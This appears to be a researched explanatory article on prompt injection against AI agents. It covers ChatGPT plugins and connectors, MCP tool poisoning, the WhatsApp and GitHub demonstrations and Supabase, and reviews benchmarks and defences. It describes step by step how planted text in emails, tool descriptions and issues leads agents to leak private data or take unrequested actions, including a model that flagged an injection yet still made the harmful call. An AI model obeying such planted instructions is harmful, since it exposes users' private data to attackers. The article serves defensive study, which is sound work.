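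This fix protected only Zapier's users. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger collected the descriptions of all 445 plugins that OpenAI had approved and found that 51 used OAuth. He took this as a sign that a plugin probably acted for the user and might have access to personal data. He tested only a sample of them and found several more vulnerable ones, so the figures do not show how common the flaw was. They are also of little use for assessing plugins that need no account access, which can still bring in an attacker's text or carry data out.

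One of the vulnerable plugins was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub. Rehberger's demonstration page could make ChatGPT create projects in the user's account, steal private code and make private projects public. Making projects public is closer to the original browser attack, because the attacker doesn't need a reply and can read the projects once they are public.

OpenAI had already published criteria for rejecting plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times and received little response. He also wrote to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some of the web addresses developers had supplied no longer worked.

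A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub, a note reporting a bug or proposing a change, without being asked. The user had enabled Chat with Code together with a plugin for reading links. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it did not ask for confirmation. The post seems to have been an accident, with no sign of an attacker. The missing confirmation had exposed users to the model's ordinary mistakes as well as to injections.

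Rehberger wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, so that users would not have to depend on every plugin developer. He proposed that one plugin should not be able to call another by default, especially for high-stakes operations, and that users should see what data ChatGPT was about to send to a plugin. In June 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that output from an untrusted tool can lead a model to take unwanted actions. But it advised developers to use trusted tools and ask users to confirm actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4 and GPT-3*.

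### Connectors and ZombieAgent

OpenAI allowed no new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and ended the existing ones on 9 April. In place of its plugin, Zapier now offers an MCP server that connects an assistant to more than 9,000 apps. OpenAI has reused the word "plugin" for a different product that bundles instructions and connected apps.

OpenAI replaced plugins with custom versions of ChatGPT, whose creators could mark an action as consequential so that the user had to approve it. ChatGPT's built-in tools had weaker protection. In 2024, Rehberger found that his older demonstration pages no longer worked, but that small changes let a web page trigger tools again, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*. One of these tools saved and deleted memories, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations.

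Later, OpenAI added connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes a set of attacks on these connectors. Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported them to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published the details in January 2026.

Rehberger's 2023 attack needed one plugin to bring in the instructions and another to reach the email. With a connected mailbox, one tool could do both. An attacker could email the instructions to the victim, and ChatGPT would find them when the victim next asked for help with Gmail. Radware points out that any connected service can both expose private data and bring in instructions. This makes it harder to apply a rule that separates tools that read strangers' text from tools that read private data, because a mailbox contains both.

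ZombieAgent could also persist across chats. If the user shared a file containing the attacker's instructions, ChatGPT could save them in its memory and follow them in later chats. Radware showed that an attacker could use this to keep collecting data or to alter a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Preventing ChatGPT from sending data out would not have stopped the harmful advice.

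Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of the attack succeeded every time, but its report does not give the number of attempts. Radware was also promoting its own protection for agents. Still, BugCrowd, the service through which Babo submitted the report, reproduced the attack before passing the report to OpenAI.

The flaw existed partly because an earlier fix failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Babo and two colleagues had previously found ShadowLeak, in which one email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a Gmail inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not notice the leak. OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT could use web addresses, and ZombieAgent got around the restriction.

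### OpenAI's current safeguards

In January 2026, OpenAI described a broader check on web addresses. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an index of the public web compiled without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. This should catch the last step of the 2023 attack, because an address containing a new summary of someone's email would not be in the index. OpenAI claims protection only against leaks through the address itself and does not promise that a page is free of harmful instructions.

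OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). OpenAI reports that its models refuse in most of the cases it knows of, but one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing with a particular user request. OpenAI therefore tries to limit what an attacker gains even when the model is fooled, as David C also advises.

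The address check would not have helped the owners of the GitHub projects, because making a project public sends nothing to an unfamiliar address. For changes like that, ChatGPT relies on approvals. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from always asking to allowing every action, and says that some actions, such as changing sharing settings, may need additional review. One setting lets ChatGPT read without approval but requires it to ask before making any change. A user who chooses it depends on OpenAI's other safeguards to stop an attack like the one on Zapier, in which ChatGPT only had to read the mailbox.

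These settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval, but they do not reduce what a connected app can access. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can also set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives. These tasks pause if an action needs approval, so the setting matters more when nobody is watching the conversation. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises developers of today's plugins to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. Rehberger similarly warned in 2023 that plugins could not blindly trust requests from ChatGPT.

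OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for people who want stronger protection, and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode restricts or turns off features that could carry data out, including live connectors, and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. The restrictions are fixed, so an injection cannot make the model lift them. The secretary could still ask about the museum's opening hours, though the stored page might be out of date. However, ChatGPT could not check the live mailbox to see who was coming unless an administrator had allowed that app.

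Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but thought its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings cannot fully block a determined attempt to steal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. OpenAI wrote in February that the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address some of the risks of connecting ChatGPT to a network. The security company Check Point later found a way to get data out despite Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

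## The WhatsApp demonstration: one tool's description changes how another is used

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak a user's WhatsApp messages because of a tool it never called. The tool's description contained the planted instructions, and the model receives that description once the user connects the tool's server, regardless of what the user then asks for. In the ChatGPT attacks, the instructions arrived in a web page or an email that the agent read during a task.

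### Poisoned, shadowing and changed descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, coined the term "tool poisoning". The attack works partly because the model reads a tool's whole description, while the user often sees only a simplified version. In the first test, the researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also read two private files and passed their contents to the server. The files were a key for logging in to other computers and Cursor's MCP settings file, which often holds the credentials for a user's other servers.

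Unlike the attack in that test, shadowing doesn't require the agent to call the poisoned tool, because one tool's description alters how the agent uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and an untrusted one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description contained instructions about email, and the agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never mentioned the change, which was visible only in the address it gave the email tool.

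A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". Clients fetch descriptions from the server again after installation, so the model may later read text that the user never approved. Beretta, Carlock and Pease warn in *MCP Tools*, a guide from the software company Elastic, that such a change does not necessarily trigger a new approval.

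### The fact-of-the-day server

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a changed description. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker-controlled server whose only tool returned a random fact of the day. On its first launch, the attacker's server gave an accurate description of the tool, and the user approved the tool. From the second launch on, the description contained instructions about sending WhatsApp messages.

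When the user next sent a message through the agent, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. Invariant Labs reports that the attack could take the entire history, but only if the agent had already loaded it into its context. Invariant Labs published a successful run but no success rate.

The agent worked with messages that WhatsApp had already decrypted for the user, so encryption did not prevent the leak. The agent then sent the history as an ordinary message from the user's own account. MCP's separation between servers did not prevent the leak either, because the attacker's text and the private messages were both in the agent's context.

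Sandboxing the fact server would not have prevented the leak. A sandbox limits what a program can do on its computer, such as which files it can open and which addresses it can contact. The fact server only had to return a tool description, which every MCP server that offers tools must be able to do. The harmful step was the agent's call to the trusted WhatsApp server, which was outside the sandbox and had the user's permission to send messages. Sandboxing the WhatsApp server as well would not have helped, since that server has to contact WhatsApp to do its job. A sandbox is still useful against a server whose own code tries to read private files.

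### An incoming message

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a second experiment, in which the attacker needed only the user's phone number. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the message entered its context, and the agent leaked the phone numbers of recent contacts.

The researchers found this version harder to carry out. The text from the first experiment did not work in a message until they adapted it to the format in which the WhatsApp server returned chats, a step they compare to early SQL injection. They also suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results may be less prominent in the agent's context. They tested neither explanation.

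Later research found that moving planted instructions the other way, from tool results to tool descriptions, can be hard too. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tried this with instructions from an older benchmark, and their success rate on the model Qwen3-8b was at most 0.1 per cent. Instructions written specifically for descriptions succeeded in 14.0 per cent of cases, or 41.8 per cent with the model's reasoning mode on. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool's result stands out because it is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description is one of many. This is almost the opposite of Invariant Labs' second explanation.

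Which channel is more dangerous seems to depend on the model. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with instructions in a tool's description and with instructions in data that a harmless tool retrieved. The two tests correspond roughly to the two WhatsApp experiments.

| Model | Success through a description | Success through retrieved data |
|---|---|---|
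| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 40% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 20% |

The results for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 fit Invariant Labs' idea that models give descriptions more authority, but those for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini do not. The retrieval figures are all multiples of five, so they probably come from few cases, and small differences between them mean little.

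### What the confirmation dialog left out

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call that leaked the chat history, but Invariant Labs found the dialog misleading. It identified the recipient only by phone number, which people who rely on their contact list may not recognise. The message also appeared to be only a short greeting, because the rest was out of view to the right and Cursor hid the scrollbar. In the earlier addition test, even the expanded dialog did not show the private key that the agent was about to send.

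These faults are in the display, and confirmation is still worth having. The host can show the user the actual call just before it runs, whatever the server's description said at installation. In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, Rehberger argues that asking before each call makes attacks at scale much harder. An attacker who has compromised a popular server would have to get the harmful call past each user separately, and one suspicious user could expose the attack.

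In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured what might happen if the host asked for permission only before data passed from one server to another.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attacks' success rate and modestly reduced the number of completed tasks, while blocking also stopped many legitimate tasks. But the results in the middle row depend on users reading each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get used to clicking "Allow". They also propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that asks the user by default. The 8.7 per cent they report for it against attacks between servers is for blocking, so asking would probably be less effective.

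For the WhatsApp call, a useful dialog would have to show at least:

- the recipient's name, or a warning that the number was not in the user's contacts
- any difference between that recipient and the person the user had asked to write to
- the whole message without sideways scrolling, or its length if it was too long to display
- whether the message included text from other chats.

Ordinary code could look up the number and display the full message. Recognising text from other chats is harder, because a search for exact copies would miss encoded data, and Invariant Labs warns that a model can encode the data it sends. Checking the recipient against the request is easy if the user typed a name or number, but harder if the user wrote "tell the others".

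Even a dialog showing all of this would not identify the text that led to the call. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) makes this point about Agno, a framework (a code library for building agents) that can ask users to confirm calls. The omission matters most when the action is plausible. The secretary would probably notice an unknown number, but might approve a message to the right member with the wrong meeting time.

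Confirmation also fails when the host doesn't prompt the user. Rehberger found that Claude's app requested permission before calling an MCP tool but not before using built-in tools such as search, and that GitHub Copilot offered an "Always Allow" option. Beretta and colleagues report that users now accept tool calls wholesale. This would have helped the fact server's attack, because a user might choose to always allow a routine action like sending a WhatsApp message.

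Seven months after the WhatsApp experiments, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients. Claude Desktop and Cline, an agent for code editors, showed every input in their dialogs, but users still had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Cursor failed all four tests. Claude Desktop resisted three attacks completely and one partly, mainly because the model refused.

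Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their tests do not establish this, because Cursor's default setting used several models, while four of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in at least some tests. The tests do give some evidence that the client matters, since Claude Desktop fully resisted the file-reading attack and Claude Code, using the same model, resisted it only partly.

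### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 cases pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. As in the first WhatsApp experiment, the agent never has to run the poisoned tool.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks' success rate averaged 36.5 per cent and ranged from 5.1 per cent for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful attacks, at 46.7 per cent, changed an input to a call the user wanted, as the fact server did with the recipient's number. The two types that made the agent take a different action succeeded in 36.7 and 26.7 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues think changed inputs are harder for a model to detect because the call itself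 still matches the request.

The agents rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the planted text. In another 18.9 per cent of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which MCPTox does not count as a success even though the description had influenced the agent. However, MCPTox counts a harmful call as a success as soon as the model produces it, without running it.

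MCP Security Bench runs the tools and then checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether a file changed. Its 2,000 cases cover 12 types of attack, of which instructions in descriptions are only one. The average success rate over all types was 40.35 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate of any model, at 60.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the user's tasks the agent completed during the attacks, and combined the two figures:

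net resilient performance = share of tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

An agent that does nothing scores zero, even though no attack on it succeeds. GPT-5 completed 84.3 per cent of tasks and 37.2 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, which gave it the best score, 53.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues added a classifier called MCIP to detect risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35 to 28.69 per cent, but task completion also fell, from 56.5 to 48.9 per cent, so the average score rose by only 1.2 points. GPT-5's score fell to 46.7 per cent.

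Maloyan and Namiot asked whether MCP itself makes attacks easier. They ran 847 scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using five MCP servers and then equivalent tools connected directly. Attacks succeeded in 52.8 per cent of cases with MCP and 26.4 per cent without it. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the rates were 61.3 and 19.7 per cent. With one server compromised, the success rate rose from 58.4 per cent when there were two servers to 78.3 per cent when there were five.

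The effect of adding servers is plausible, but the doubling is more surprising. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the doubling to the lack of boundaries between MCP servers. However, tools connected directly also share one context, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lets the user's task finish normally. After the last legitimate tool call, the agent calls the attacker's logging tool, which receives the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B with servers for GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance data and the browser tool Playwright, using 555 requests in all.

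In the 18 pairs of model and server that worked properly, the attack succeeded in 62.6 to 100 per cent of cases. It never succeeded against GPT-5 with the other two servers, but only because GPT-5 produced tool calls in an invalid format, which is not evidence of resistance. In 16 of the 18 working pairs, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who judged the agent by its answers would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

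Unlike the first WhatsApp attack, this one requires a call to the attacker's own tool, so a confirmation dialog could show the user a tool unrelated to the request. That should be easier to notice than a changed phone number. Hu and colleagues therefore want the host to authorise such additional calls separately.

### Results on newer models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations (11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework). They ran a poisoned server beside a legitimate one that could read files and contact websites, and planted a secret file for the agent to leak. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the 9,215 runs that gave a result.

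| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These figures include cases where the agent only called the attacker's tool or read the planted file. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their own server in 12.1 per cent of the successes. They built some of the attacker's tools to record a call without sending anything, so the other attacks would not necessarily have been harmless.

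Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to those models being better at following instructions. This pattern no longer holds for every developer. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, at 21.6 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli think developers' investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age.

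Refusals were rare in MCPTox, but here Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Low rates need careful interpretation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6 per cent here but 70.9 per cent in MCPTox, so figures from different benchmarks are not comparable. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a model could score well simply because it was bad at using tools. Their scenarios also came from published techniques, and newer models may have been trained on similar examples.

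*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools for agents in web browsers, also found uneven progress. The success rate of one attack that used misleading descriptions fell from 75 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 72 per cent on GPT-4o to 78 per cent on GPT-5.4. Attacks that exploited the protocol instead of the wording remained almost as successful as before.

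### Pinned descriptions, scanners and what clients do now

Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of the description, which is a short code that changes if the text changes. Before using the tool again, the client compares the stored hash with the hash of the current description. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* recommends an alert whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description.

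Pinning would have caught the fact server at its second launch. It would not help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it, or in the second WhatsApp experiment, where the attacker changed no description. Honest developers also update their descriptions, so asking for approval after every change would add to the requests that users click through. Showing only the changed words would make those requests quicker to check.

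None of the 12 configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared tool descriptions over time or checked their content. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 per cent of the time. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent because it rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither framework's developers designed this behaviour as a defence against tool poisoning.

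Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem of changed descriptions to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit. The maintainers rejected the report, replying that the host should protect against this by reviewing tool calls, and that a notification the attacker controls would not protect anyone. They are right that a malicious server could fail to announce a change, but a client can detect the change by comparing hashes, without the server's help. The WhatsApp dialog also shows how much a review of tool calls can miss.

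Scanners look for suspicious descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. At that rate, a user with 100 harmless tools would get about seven false alarms. Six of the nine harmless descriptions it flagged mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as saying which one to use instead. Shadowing is hard to detect because good descriptions also affect how agents use other tools.

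Scanners that use language models have had mixed results. Beretta and colleagues used a model to detect malicious descriptions, and it flagged several of their own examples, though they call this a demonstration, not a finished product. Hu and colleagues found that a similar check only reduced the success rate of their attack on GPT-4o with the GitHub server from 62.6 to 55.4 per cent. A detector based on a model's internal activity flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions, but also 85.5 per cent of harmless ones. Another detector, DataSentinel, flagged none of the 100 malicious descriptions. Invariant Labs sells agent security products and promoted its own scanner alongside the WhatsApp experiments, which is a reason to give more weight to these independent tests.

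Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop let users turn off individual tools, according to Beretta and colleagues, and Trail of Bits advises disabling servers that are not in use. This precaution is simple and effective because a description that never enters the context cannot influence the agent. Automatic checks were less common. Huang and colleagues found none in five of the seven clients they studied and only partial ones in Cline and Gemini CLI.

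Several developers think users should keep malicious servers out. Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework because an attacker would already have to control a server, and AutoGen's documentation tells developers to treat MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer about its Haystack framework but promised to clarify the documentation. LangChain's developers replied that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged.

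Choosing servers carefully reduces the risk, but users often get poor advice about it. Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 installation guides and found that 73 per cent told readers to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. Even careful users could have approved the fact server, because its description was accurate when they read it. The second WhatsApp experiment needed no malicious server, and the same problem affects agents whose tools all come from a trusted company such as GitHub.

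## The GitHub demonstration: one token for public and private repositories

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that an agent could publish private information from a GitHub account even though every GitHub tool it used came from GitHub. This was possible because the agent had access to the user's public and private repositories at the same time. Nobody had tampered with a tool's description, and the server's code worked as intended.

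GitHub stores each project in a repository, a collection of files with a record of their changes. Anyone can read a public repository and open an issue in it, but only people the owner has given access can read a private one. A person proposes a change to the files by opening a pull request, which the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read pull requests in a public repository.

### From an open issue to a pull request

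Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server. They played the attacker by opening an issue in the game's repository. The issue looked like a suggestion for giving the author more recognition, but it included a request for information from the author's other repositories. To trigger the attack, the user only had to ask Claude to look at the open issues.

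| Step | What happened | What permitted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker opened an issue in the public repository | GitHub lets outsiders open issues there |
| 2 | At the user's request, Claude fetched the open issues | Access to the public repository, which anyone can read |
| 3 | Claude followed the planted instructions and read private repositories | The user's access to those repositories |
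| 4 | Claude put what it found into a pull request in the public repository | The user's permission to propose changes there |
| 5 | The attacker could read the pull request | Public access |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, everyone could see the pull request, although the information did not go straight into the project's files. Rejecting the request afterwards would not have kept the information private.

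Only the third step used a permission the attacker lacked. Outsiders can open pull requests on a public repository, so the attacker needed Claude only to put private information in one. The server could access that information because it was acting through the user's account.

Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, so a careful user who had not switched to "Always Allow" could have stopped the attack at the third step.

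Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem with patches alone. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* similarly concluded that "everything here is working as designed". heise online partly blamed careless users and partly MCP, which it thought took no account of security. But the attack did not require MCP, because a developer who connected Claude to GitHub without it could give Claude the same permissions and let it read the same issue.

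### Toxic agent flows and the lethal trifecta

Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. A developer might routinely ask an agent to read an issue, open a private file or create a pull request, so a check that looked at each call alone could approve all of them. The harm came from moving information from a private repository to a public one on a stranger's instructions.

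Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He had worried that users would create this combination by connecting several MCP servers, but GitHub's server provided all three "in a single package", as he wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

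Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak:

| What the designer removes | How | What happens to the attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the agent access to the public repository only | Claude may obey the issue, but it finds nothing private to publish | Help with private projects |
| Untrusted content | Hide text written by outsiders | Claude never reads the planted instructions | Bug reports from the public |
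| The way out | Let the agent read but not write, and give it no other means of sending data | Private information may enter the conversation but does not reach the attacker | Changes made by the agent |

The measure in the middle row would also prevent other attacks by outsiders, while the other two only protect against theft. An agent without access to private data could still obey an instruction to propose a harmful change to the game's code, and an agent that cannot write could still give its user a misleading summary.

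It is also hard to block every route by which data can leave. Willison lists web requests, images that load from an attacker's server and links for the user to click as possible routes. Companies have usually fixed their own products by blocking whichever route a researcher had used, but they cannot do this for a user who connects other tools. If the user in the demonstration had blocked pull requests but also connected a web reader, Claude could have sent the salary out in a web address, as ChatGPT did with the email in 2023.

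### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. Its program Guardrails checks tool calls as the agent makes them. Suppose that a and b are both calls that act on a repository, and that a comes before b. The rule blocks b if

owner(a) ≠ owner(b) or repository(a) ≠ repository(b).

The owner matters because two people can use the same name for different repositories.

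Suppose the walking club keeps its website's code in a public repository and its membership records in a private one. A visitor opens an issue reporting that the site shows the wrong date for an outing, and someone else plants instructions in a second issue. The secretary then asks an agent to fix the date.

| Call | Repository | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the open issues | club/website | Allowed |
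| 2. Read the page with the wrong date | club/website | Allowed |
| 3. Read the membership records, as the planted issue asks | club/members | Blocked |
| 4. Check the code of the calendar component the site uses | calendar-makers/calendar | Blocked |
| 5. Propose a correction to the page | club/website | Allowed, provided the program carries on after a refusal and ignores refused calls |

The third call is the attack, but the fourth is a legitimate part of the task, because the error might be in the calendar component rather than the club's own page. The rule blocks the fourth call even though the component's code is public, because it compares repository names without checking who can read each repository. A rule that also checked visibility could let the agent read more public code and still keep it away from the membership records.

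The rule also depends on the developer's list of calls that act on a repository. A search across all the user's repositories may not name a specific one, so the developer has to decide separately whether to allow it. That decision matters because the demonstration leaked the names of private repositories, among other data. The rule also doesn't cover other tools, so an agent working only in the membership repository could still email a record to someone if it had a mailbox.

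A narrower access token would also have stopped the demonstration. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* explains that a token limited to public repositories gives an injection nothing private to read. Invariant Labs accepts that tokens offer some protection but considers them too rigid. A developer with ten projects might need ten tokens and have to switch between them, whereas the session rule lets the first call select the repository.

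GitHub enforces a token's limits on every request, whichever program sends it. The session rule, though more flexible, works only where a program checks the agent's calls, and it would not limit a thief who copied the agent's token, which still covers everything. The narrower token is therefore better protection for a task that needs only one repository. The session rule is more useful to someone who moves between projects all day and would otherwise give the agent a broad token with no rule.

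### GitHub's safeguards

GitHub added several protections to its server over the following months, though some would not have stopped this attack. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs to tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as tokens, keys and credentials. The protection is on by default, and the server blocks a call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to proceed. This can stop an agent from pasting a password into a public issue, but the pull request in the demonstration would probably have passed because salaries and the names of private projects are not secrets of this kind.

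In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would also remove hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter, which is also on by default, takes out invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that a human reader would not see. This makes an attack easier for people to notice, but the issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration was already written in visible English.

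The same announcement introduced lockdown mode, an optional setting that comes closer to removing untrusted content. In a public repository, it shows the agent only text from people with push access, whom the owner allows to change the files directly. In 2025, before the announcement, DevClass called a proposal for such a filter interesting but crude because it would hide many useful contributions. In the club's case, it would hide both the planted issue and the visitor's report of the wrong date. Lockdown mode doesn't affect private repositories.

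The first version of lockdown mode might not have stopped the demonstration. GitHub's announcement lists the calls it covers as those that read an individual issue or pull request, its comments, its reviews or its sub-issues. The list does not include the call that lists a repository's open issues, which is how Claude found the planted one. GitHub's later documentation describes the protection more broadly, as filtering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

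Lockdown mode also had a flaw. GitLab's June 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-48529*, explains that when several people used one copy of the server over the network, it kept the credentials of whoever logged in first and used them for everyone's lockdown checks. This made the server a confused deputy in the very check that determines whose text to trust. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server*, it could misclassify outsiders' content or expose stored data that only the first user was entitled to see. If the first user's token expired, the protection could fail entirely. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2.

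Users can also limit which tools the server offers. It has a read-only mode, and since December 2025 users have been able to choose individual tools. In GitHub's example, someone needs one tool for reading files and another for reading pull requests. Previously, that person had to load both groups containing those tools, 27 tools in all. GitHub presented the change mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also helps security. An agent with only those two tools could still read a private file but could not publish it through GitHub.

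Invariant Labs was right that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, but GitHub could do more on its server than that claim suggests. Lockdown mode and read-only mode each remove one part of the trifecta, though users have to turn them on and accept that the agent can do less useful work.

### Support tickets at Supabase and projects in Azure DevOps

In July 2025, the firm General Analysis described a similar attack on the MCP server for Supabase, a database provider used by many small applications. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a developer asking the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker posing as a customer. The agent follows the instructions, reading private tables and writing their contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

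The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each customer can see. General Analysis says the agent bypassed it by working under an administrative role. That September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but added that a server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". Both descriptions can be true, because the rules still applied to the customer while the agent's role was exempt from them. The customer could influence the agent.

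Limiting the agent to one project per session, which Supabase already supported, would not have helped here because the customer's message and the private tables were in the same database. Separating them would require a narrower database role, such as one that could read support tickets but no other tables.

Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, but stressed that no customer had reported one through MCP. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, the data a running application uses, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

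This advice is sound, but it rules out the task in the example, because a developer needs the real tickets to learn what customers are complaining about. Supabase's current instructions also recommend read-only mode by default, which would have prevented the agent from copying private data into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the agent can read sensitive data and may have another way to reveal it.

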